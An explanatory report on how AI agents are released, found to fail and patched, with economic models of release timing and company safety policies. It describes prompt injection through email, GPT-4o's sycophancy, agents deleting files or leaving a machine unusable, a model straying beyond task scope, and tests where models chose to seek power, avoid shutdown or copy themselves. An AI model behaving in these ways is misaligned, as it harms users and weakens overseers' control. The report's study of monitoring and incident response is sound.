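# How AI agents are launched, found to fail, and patched

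## What the cycle consists of

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines rather than only producing text. Companies release agents before anyone knows all the ways they can fail. The companies learn of many failures from users, outside researchers or victims, and repair the agents while customers keep using them. This sequence of release, discovery, repair and re-release is the launch-and-patch cycle. Makers of ordinary software have long worked this way, but an agent's failure is often an action it has already taken in the customer's name and with the customer's accounts.

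Suppose a company launches an agent that manages email. It can read a customer's inbox, write replies, file messages and delete them. Staff tested it for six weeks, mostly on made-up inboxes. Shortly after launch, an accountant asks it to clear out duplicates. One supplier has sent her a near-identical invoice every month for four years, and the agent permanently deletes 47 of the 48. She finds out nine days later, when she needs one, and writes to the company. An engineer searches the logs and finds thirty other customers with the same kind of loss. That evening the company removes the agent's ability to delete permanently. The next morning it adds a standing instruction to ask before removing anything with an attachment. A month later, engineers test a retrained version on reconstructions of the 31 inboxes. The company then restores the delete function, now with a thirty-day bin, and mentions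 "improved handling of similar messages" in the release notes.

Nobody attacked or tricked the agent in this story, so this was a no-adversary failure. The nine days make up most of the detection lag, which is the time from when a failure starts to when someone who can stop it discovers it.

### Agents, vulnerabilities and incidents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, bases its definition of an agent on a loop. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, plans a step. The software around it carries out the step and feeds the outcome back, and the model plans again. Under this definition, a system without that loop is not an agent, however capable its model.

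The harness is the software around the model that gives it its tools, instructions, permissions and limits. (Reid and colleagues call added tools and memory a scaffold; this report uses "harness" for both.) In the email example, the harness holds the login to the accountant's mailbox and the list of operations the agent may perform there. It also holds the system prompt, which is text from the developer that the model receives along with the user's messages. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a commercial product of this sort. Each "dot" is an always-on agent with its own computer. It works across the apps its user has chosen to connect, under rules the user can set, and a separate check runs before it acts. A company can change what an agent does by changing the harness and not the model, which matters a good deal when a fix is needed the same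 day.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. Software makers and their customers track known vulnerabilities through a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each one a standard number. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several agent flaws with CVE numbers, including flaws in GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

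An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm or came close to it, though usage varies. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's wording. Anyone who counts failures also has to distinguish vulnerabilities from incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, lists a disclosed vulnerability and a later wave of attacks on it separately only if the later event has its own source and raises a separate question of whether harm occurred.

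Prompt injection is the vulnerability most specific to agents. Someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming message, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which testers used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal a user's sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Because testers got the data, the case shows a vulnerability and not yet harm to a customer. If a stranger's message had made the accountant's agent forward her invoices, that would have been an incident.

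A chatbot's wrong answer has to be believed and acted on by a person before it has consequences, but an agent can act on its own error. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an investigator may need to reconstruct only one question and one answer to explain a chatbot's failure. For an agent, the investigator has to reconstruct a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory look-ups, with direct effects on the operating system and connected services. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes in 2024 and left the computer unusable. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has sent a payment or a file to another company, the sender cannot reverse it alone, and recourse runs "at human or legal speed".

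Fixing the agent and repairing the damage it caused are separate jobs. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for agents, starts from the routine that computer security teams already follow: detect the incident, limit its impact, restore normal operation, and make a repeat less likely. Removing the email agent's delete function protected the next customer, but the accountant still needed a backup. A failure is recoverable if people can notice it, stop it and repair the damage before it causes lasting harm on a large scale. The accountant's case probably qualifies, if the supplier kept copies.

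### From testing to disclosure

Companies divide the process leading to release in different ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes three phases: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from one phase to the next, according to a summary on a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During and after those phases, an agent goes through testing, limited release, general release, discovery of a failure, triage, fix, check and disclosure. These steps do not always happen in this order, as companies often apply a first fix before they understand the fault.

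**Testing before release.** At this stage, only the company's staff and the outsiders it lets in can find a failure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such testing can miss a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The case concerns a chatbot, but agents go through the same kinds of tests. The update did well on automated tests, but the safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Expert testers, who spend time talking to a new model, had the best chance of catching the problem, and some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI then tried the model with a small number of real users, who liked it, and launched it.

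Agents are hard to test because they combine tools, data sources and other agents while they run. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing. Testing still stops some releases. In *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Kobie (2026) reported that OpenAI held back the next version of its Astra model in September 2026 because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

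**Limited release** usually begins with internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. At OpenAI, staff take the model out of its sealed research environment and give it real work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and OpenAI treats this step as a major change in risk. Employees can discover failures at this stage, as can the automated monitors that OpenAI runs on all internal use of its most advanced models. In 2026 OpenAI paused a model built for long-running tasks after internal use exposed failures that the company's tests had missed, as it describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Since November 2026 it has also let outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine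 models, safeguards and monitoring on site, under arrangements set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The developer next releases the model to selected customers. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, then opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026, with general availability planned for later (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities in their own systems before wider access, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Early customers try tasks that no tester thought of, but because there are few of them, a failure that affects one user in a hundred thousand will probably not show up.

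After **general release**, almost anyone can discover a failure, including people who never chose to use the product, such as someone who receives an email that the agent should not have sent. Independent security researchers can examine the agent without asking permission, and so can attackers, who have good reason to keep their findings secret. OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to search past activity for misuse and for misbehaviour by the model, and it can connect evidence across accounts that no single user could see together.

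**Discovery and triage.** When a report arrives, someone must work out whether the problem is real, how far it extends and who owns it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes a process in which the team first confirms that the agent can produce the harmful effect. The team then lists the affected users, credentials and environments, and records how long the exposure has lasted. Finally, it decides whether to repair the weakness, reduce it, or accept it for a fixed period with a named person answerable for the risk. Without such a process, according to the paper, a team reviews one alarming action and closes the case, and the same settings later produce another. In the email story, if an engineer had only restored the accountant's invoices, thirty other customers would have had to discover the problem themselves.

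**Fix and check.** A check should establish that the harmful effect has gone, become narrower or been reliably gated everywhere it existed. This is difficult with agents because the same agent may act differently when put in the same situation again. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also noted that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because engineers cannot rebuild the old environment exactly. A check may therefore reveal that a fix has failed, or it may give a clean result only because the fault did not happen to recur. Users and outside researchers sometimes find out later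 whether the fix worked.

**Disclosure.** Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability privately to the maker and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. In a silent fix, the maker repairs a flaw without telling users or the public about it, and the email company's release note comes close to this. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). 日本時事新聞 reported that under its current policy the company investigates any breach of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed, and any employee can propose a case for publication. Disclosure can restart the cycle at another company that reads the account and finds the same flaw in its own agent.

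### Five kinds of fix

A fix is any change made after release to stop a failure. Almost all fixes depend on the maker still running the agent, or at least supplying its software. If a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people hold copies that the company can't update or recall. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that companies that share weights should consider how a malicious party might modify them. The discussion below of how far fixes reach therefore applies only to agents that the maker still serves.

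*Changing the instructions* is usually the quickest fix. OpenAI's staff concluded on Sunday 27 April 2025 that the GPT-4o update was misbehaving, and they changed the system prompt late that night. The new prompt applies to every conversation in the developer's own apps. It may not apply to products that other companies have built on the same model because, as Ezell and colleagues note, those products need not use the developer's system prompt. New instructions can also affect conversations they weren't meant for. In May 2025 someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to direct its response on one political topic, and Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Models may also forget their instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which is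 when an agent most needs them.

*Cutting permissions or tools* can be nearly as fast, and it does not depend on the model following instructions, because an agent without a delete function cannot delete. If the maker removes a tool from its own harness, the change reaches every customer; if customers granted the permission themselves, each may have to withdraw it. Reid and colleagues describe systems that verify an agent's authority when a job starts but not again when it acts, so a running job could keep using a permission that its owner has just revoked. Cutting a tool also makes the agent less useful, because customers wanted it to do what it no longer can. A milder version keeps the tool but makes the agent ask before using it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* warns that badly placed approval requests tire people out until they click through without reading, and recommends putting strong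 controls only where the agent's authority becomes consequential.

*Adding a filter or monitor* puts a check around the model without changing it. A filter for one known pattern might take hours to build, while a monitor that judges an agent's whole course of action takes longer and then needs tuning. Either one covers whatever traffic passes through it. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model follows the entire run, can pause the session, and alerts the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less. A stricter monitor usually catches more failures but also stops more legitimate work. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a scanner that inspects an agent's tools for malicious instructions and misses some.

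*Rollback or withdrawal* returns users to an earlier version or takes the product away. Rolling back GPT-4o took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Stopping a model outright can be much faster. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI has a central control for its research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the command, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. A rollback reaches every copy the company serves, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents started by another agent may keep running after someone shuts down the one that started them. A rollback also removes whatever the newer version did better, including any fixes that came with it.

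*Retraining the model* is slow. In roughly the first year after GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, each with new training, or about one every ten weeks. Of the five fixes, only retraining changes the model's own tendencies, and the changes affect every product that uses the new model, including other companies' products once they switch to it. Retraining also has the widest side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that editing a model can lower its performance on unrelated tests, and that rewarding it for refusing malicious requests can teach it to refuse too much. The GPT-4o failure also came from retraining. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and its early assessment was that together they had tipped the model towards flattery.

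Companies seldom rely on only one of these fixes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, for example, besides the rollback, OpenAI promised changes to training, system prompts and guardrails.

### Iterative deployment

Some developers regard this cycle as a safety method in itself. OpenAI has argued at length for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing AI systems in widening steps so that lessons from each step improve the next. It once expected artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in a sudden leap, and it treated early systems with outsized caution; in 2019 it initially withheld its model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and argues that learning from the current one is the way to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company argues that gradual release shows how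 people use and misuse a system, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from the technology. Where risks become unacceptable, it foresees restricting a system to trusted users or controlled settings. In July 2026, OpenAI added the more technical argument that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer needs limited, monitored use and the ability to pause or roll back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, calls the strategy one of the most important things the company has figured out, though not its only safety strategy, and promises that "we will learn quickly and course-correct" (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*).

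According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's account of its approach favors releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

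## What economic and statistical models predict

OpenAI and Brundage disagree about how much a company should know about an agent before releasing it. Economists studied this question for ordinary software long before AI agents existed.

### Why cheap repairs lead to early releases

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software firm that can release a product early with many bugs or later with fewer. The firm pays to write a patch once and can then copy it for almost nothing, so the patch costs about the same for ten customers as for ten million. A car maker that discovers a faulty brake, by contrast, has to pay to repair every car. The software firm therefore has a reason to release early with more bugs and patch them later, when it has more customers to spread the cost over. Investing more in its ability to patch also lets the firm release earlier, and releasing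 earlier gives it more reason to invest in patching.

Earlier release can be good for buyers. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to the model, the firm whose product was worth more to customers released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers still got more value from it because they could use it sooner and the firm spent more on repairs. A monopolist released later, and with fewer bugs, than would have been best for society, so in this model some of the hurry that competition causes is an improvement. The monopolist probably waits because it sells fewer copies at a higher price, and so has fewer copies over which to spread the cost of patching. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds that, at similar costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more defects than a maker of physical goods would, but invests more in fixing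 them afterwards.

Competition may also affect how quickly firms repair products they have already sold. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared how long vendors took to patch flaws they shared with other vendors. It found evidence that patching times depended both on whether direct rivals had the same flaw and on whether firms in other markets did.

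In 2003, a software patch helped only the customers who installed it. This was still a problem in 2017, when the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. By contrast, a company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, which makes patching more attractive. But *Patching the Cloud* (2015) points out that a vendor that hosts its software also bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves, which gives it a reason to be careful.

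### A small model of testing time

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A company tests an agent for T weeks before releasing it. Each week of delay costs the company c, for example because customers sign up with a rival. Testing removes a steady share of the remaining danger each week, so the damage the company expects after release is D·exp(−λT). Here D is the damage it would expect with no testing at all, and λ measures how fast testing works. The company wants the total, cT + D·exp(−λT), to be as small as possible. It should stop when another week of testing would cost as much as the damage it prevents, which happens at

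T = (1/λ) ln(λD/c).

The expected damage that remains at that point is c/λ.

Suppose λ is 0.2, so each week of testing removes about 18% of the remaining danger, and D is 100. If a week of delay costs 1, the company should test for about 15 weeks, which leaves damage of 5. If a competitor appears and the weekly cost of delay rises to 5, the best testing time falls to about 7 weeks and the damage left rises to 25.

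Now suppose the company gets better at patching, which halves D to 50. Testing falls to about 3.5 weeks, and the remaining damage stays at 25 because D doesn't appear in c/λ. The company uses the whole benefit of better patching to launch earlier. Half of the original danger is still present on launch day, up from a quarter, but each failure does half as much damage. If patching improved until D was only 25, the company would not test at all.

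The model leaves out harm to outsiders, since D includes only damage the company pays for through refunds, lawsuits or lost customers. If outsiders suffer an equal amount of damage, the best testing time for society is about 10 weeks, but the company still stops at 7. Competition can also make delay much more costly for the company than for society. When a customer gives up waiting and buys a rival's agent, the company loses the whole sale, but the customer loses only the difference between the two products.

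The model also assumes that patching reduces every kind of damage, but no patch would have brought back the accountant's invoices. Suppose 60 of the 100 units of damage are permanent. Better patching then halves only the other 40, so D falls to 80 and the company should test for almost 6 weeks. If it wrongly treats all the damage as patchable, it will release after 3.5 weeks and leave damage of 40. The problem is worse for a very large disaster, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

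### Races between developers

In the testing model, a rival's only effect is to raise the cost of delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the rivals themselves, as n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

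Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds danger in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. If it is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves each team's safety level.

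What the teams know about each other matters too. With enmity at its maximum of 1 and μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. In the last row, the winner's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row roughly described AI research, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Companies now publish benchmark scores with their major models, so they are probably closer to the last row.

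More rivals or more knowledge can sometimes reduce the risk. Adding teams can help when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 8, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

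Unlike the company in the testing model, a team in this race suffers fully from any disaster it causes. It still takes too little care because it also dislikes losing. Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would therefore not be enough to remove the pressure. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through shared projects, merging teams, or agreeing on more safety than each team would choose alone.

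However, the model describes the market for agents poorly. It has one race, one winner and one chance of disaster, and it leaves out people finding faults in early versions and repairing them. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some safety work helps a company compete, because a company whose agent deletes customers' files will lose customers. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could have different levels of enmity or uncertain information, and that the process could unfold over time rather than jump straight to the equilibrium. The model fits best if nobody can recover from the first serious failure. For ordinary launches, it gives a reason to expect pressure to do less safety work but doesn't estimate how strong that pressure is.

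### Should uncertainty slow release down or speed it up?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a general argument for caution before doing something irreversible. *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) restates it using a forest that its owner could clear now or next year. Here is that example with invented numbers and no discounting. Clearing the forest now earns the owner 10 this year. Next year, the owner will learn how valuable the standing forest is. There is a 30% chance that it is very valuable, in which case having cleared it costs the owner 50. Otherwise, having cleared it earns the owner another 40.

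If the owner clears the forest now, the expected total is 10 − 15 + 28 = 23. If the owner waits, the expected total is 28, because the owner gives up this year's 10 but avoids the risk of the loss by clearing next year only if the news is good. Clearing now would be better only if it earned more than 15 this year. That 15 is the option value of leaving the forest alone, and it exists even for an owner who does not mind taking risks.

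Waiting is worthwhile in this example only because the news arrives next year whatever the owner does. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption as confidence grows.

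In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay sacrifices relatively little when future gains are growing quickly. If the damage is small enough for the technology to be worth using even after a disaster, faster growth leads to faster adoption.

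Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms in their model adopt new technology too early because the firms consider only part of the damage it could cause. They recommend taxes that vary by sector or, where such taxes are impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

These results depend on the assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave to future work the case in which early use teaches society about the danger.

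*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models that case over two periods. AI brings a benefit b and, if it turns out to be harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt AI, so it rises from zero if nobody adopts to one if everyone does.

If adoption is reversible, society can try AI in the first period and stop if it finds harm. With p for the probability of harm and δ for the weight on the second period, full adoption is worth b − pd + δ(1 − p)b. Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. Without any learning, a planner would refuse AI if the probability of harm were above 25%. With learning, the planner should accept a probability of up to about 39%, because the expected loss in the first period buys useful information. (The January 2024 draft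 prints the general threshold with d − δb in the denominator, but the payoff formula gives d + δb, and the 39% uses that.)

If adoption is irreversible, a planner who can learn from use should start with only some users. With the same numbers and a 20% probability of harm, a planner who could not learn would adopt fully, while one who learns should start with about 69% of users. At a 26% probability, the planner who could not learn would not adopt at all, while the one who learns should start with about 47%. The ability to learn can therefore lower or raise initial adoption, depending on the probability of harm.

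Gans also ran his model with the assumption of Acemoglu and Lensman, which he calls "lab learning". This table gives his results for first-period adoption, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything:

| How society learns about harm | Society can reverse adoption | Society cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| From use | More adoption | Less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| From waiting or laboratory work | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

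"Optimistic" here means that the expected benefit was larger than the expected harm at the start. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly about where knowledge comes from. How much people should risk for that knowledge then depends on whether they can reverse adoption.

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment belongs in the top left of this table, because the company learns from use and can pause or roll back. This seems about right for a tool that drafts emails for a person to send. It fits less well for an agent that can delete files or make payments, because the company can withdraw the agent but can't undo what it has already done. What a company can learn without customers also depends on the failure. A security team can discover many prompt injection flaws on its own, but a tester wouldn't think to invent something like the accountant's 48 nearly identical invoices.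 Gans adds that laboratory work can show the direct effects of AI but not how people change their behaviour once they all have it.

His planner acts in society's interest and stops as soon as harm is discovered. In the launch-and-patch cycle, a company that profits from continuing is often the first to see the evidence, so the model is a weaker defense of what companies do.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a company makes the decision. The company learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, and it cannot scale back down. Its interests differ from the public's because it may ignore some of the harm or receive an outsized share of the gains. A side effect may appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough. For example, if customers need their old invoices only at tax time, launching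 to ten times as many of them in June may not reveal the missing files much before the following spring.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in and charges nothing below it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up itself with the information it has. They proved that this policy gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and whichever of the modelled preferences it has. The intuition is that the company is more eager to take risks than the public, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, it probably has a reason for caution that the public would share. They also proved that, when technology has a finite number of levels, of the policies with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would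 never later have reason to replace.

A phased release is a little like a speed limit that the company sets for itself and can raise when a rival launches. A regulator would also need to measure how widely an agent is used and what it can do. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them. They also don't claim that AI already needs such limits. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, because larger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal.

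### Why use finds what tests miss

An agent that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure may still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, since an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At five million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,500 failures a day. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take about 15 million tests without a failure.

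Testing is likely to miss a rarer fault entirely. One that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests, but would happen about 50 times a day after launch. Customers would run their first 10,000 tasks in under three minutes, though someone would still have to notice any failure.

This arithmetic overstates how much a company learns from the tests, because it assumes that they are independent and resemble real work. A company that generates 10,000 tests from fifty templates may learn little more than it would from fifty tests. The arithmetic also shows a weakness in the testing model above, which assumes that every week removes the same share of the danger. In practice, the first weeks probably remove the common failures and leave the rare ones.

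*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An ordinary test records whether a model gave a bad answer to a query. The researchers instead measured how likely the model was to give one, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A model can pass an ordinary test on two queries even though its chance of answering badly is one in a billion for the first and one in a hundred for the second. The researchers calculated these chances from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sending it the same query hundreds of times, which takes more computation.

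They then kept the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Let p be a query's elicitation probability. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that −log(−log p) for the worst queries should rise in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to their ten points and extended it. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, the line predicts about 0.6% for the worst in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000.

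The main experiment by Jones and colleagues was about misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They then used a small sample of queries to forecast the worst query in a large set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

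Across all the sample sizes tested, from 100 to 1,000 queries, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. In absolute terms, the errors averaged under two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. For a company deciding whether to launch, the more important comparison is probably how often each method was too optimistic. This method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries and not just the worst ones.

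Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a bad answer, at least one bad answer is more than 99% likely. A company that looks only for queries that reliably break its model will miss this risk.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to how agents are used and involved no attacker. They generated 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They used a small sample of the prompts to forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that option under any prompt, and the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. For questions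 where no prompt in the sample had made the bad option the more likely choice, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A company would most want forecasts for these questions, but the advantage on them was modest. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in an open-ended situation.

The method has other limits when applied to agents. It assumes customers will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did and attackers will not adapt to the model. The researchers checked forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, because checking against millions or billions would have cost too much. An agent's task can also take hours, so repeating each one hundreds of times is expensive. Above all, testers have to name a behaviour before they can forecast it, and nobody at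 the email company would have requested a forecast for the deletion of near-identical invoices.

Some of these problems shrink after launch. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the queries are real and a company could estimate how much longer it can run a model at low risk. The company would then have a warning before the first failure.

### What the models leave open

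None of these models can establish how companies behave, and their results depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge great uncertainty about the values in their model. Applying the testing model would require knowing what a week of delay costs a company, how quickly its tests reduce danger, and how much of the possible damage it would pay for.

Even good evidence that companies test for less time, which the next section examines, would not by itself show that their agents had become more dangerous. In the testing model, a company whose delay cost is 5 will test for about 7 weeks and leave damage of 25. If it builds automated tests that work twice as fast, raising λ to 0.4, it will test for only about 5 weeks, and the damage left will fall to 12.5. If instead its delay cost rises to about 7, it will also test for about 5 weeks, but the damage left will rise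 to around 35. An outsider who knew only that the company had cut its testing from 7 weeks to 5 could not tell whether the remaining damage had risen or fallen.

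## What company documents, insiders and surveys show about pressure to ship

The best evidence that competition changes release decisions would be a company's dated launch plan and a list of the tests it dropped to meet the date. No major AI company appears to have published such a record. The available evidence is company policies, accounts from staff and testers, a few cases where a company visibly slowed down, and surveys. A policy shows only what a company allows itself to do, and a tester may know how long testing lasted but not why it lasted that long.

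### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe risks from AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or that improves itself. It has two danger levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. Under a section added in April 2025, if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that capability area. It may do so only if the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", it acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer".

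OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards prevent less harm when a rival is careless, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the rival's model instead. This is reasonable up to a point, but it lets the least careful company determine how far the others may relax their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI does not appear to have used it so far.

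Rivals can also affect an ordinary release decision. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from dangerous models that other companies have already released. The clause's requirement for public acknowledgement does not apply to this step.

Anthropic changed its policy more. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, as Firstpost describes it, required Anthropic to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Anthropic removed that requirement in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit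 to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. The policy adds that if careful companies paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

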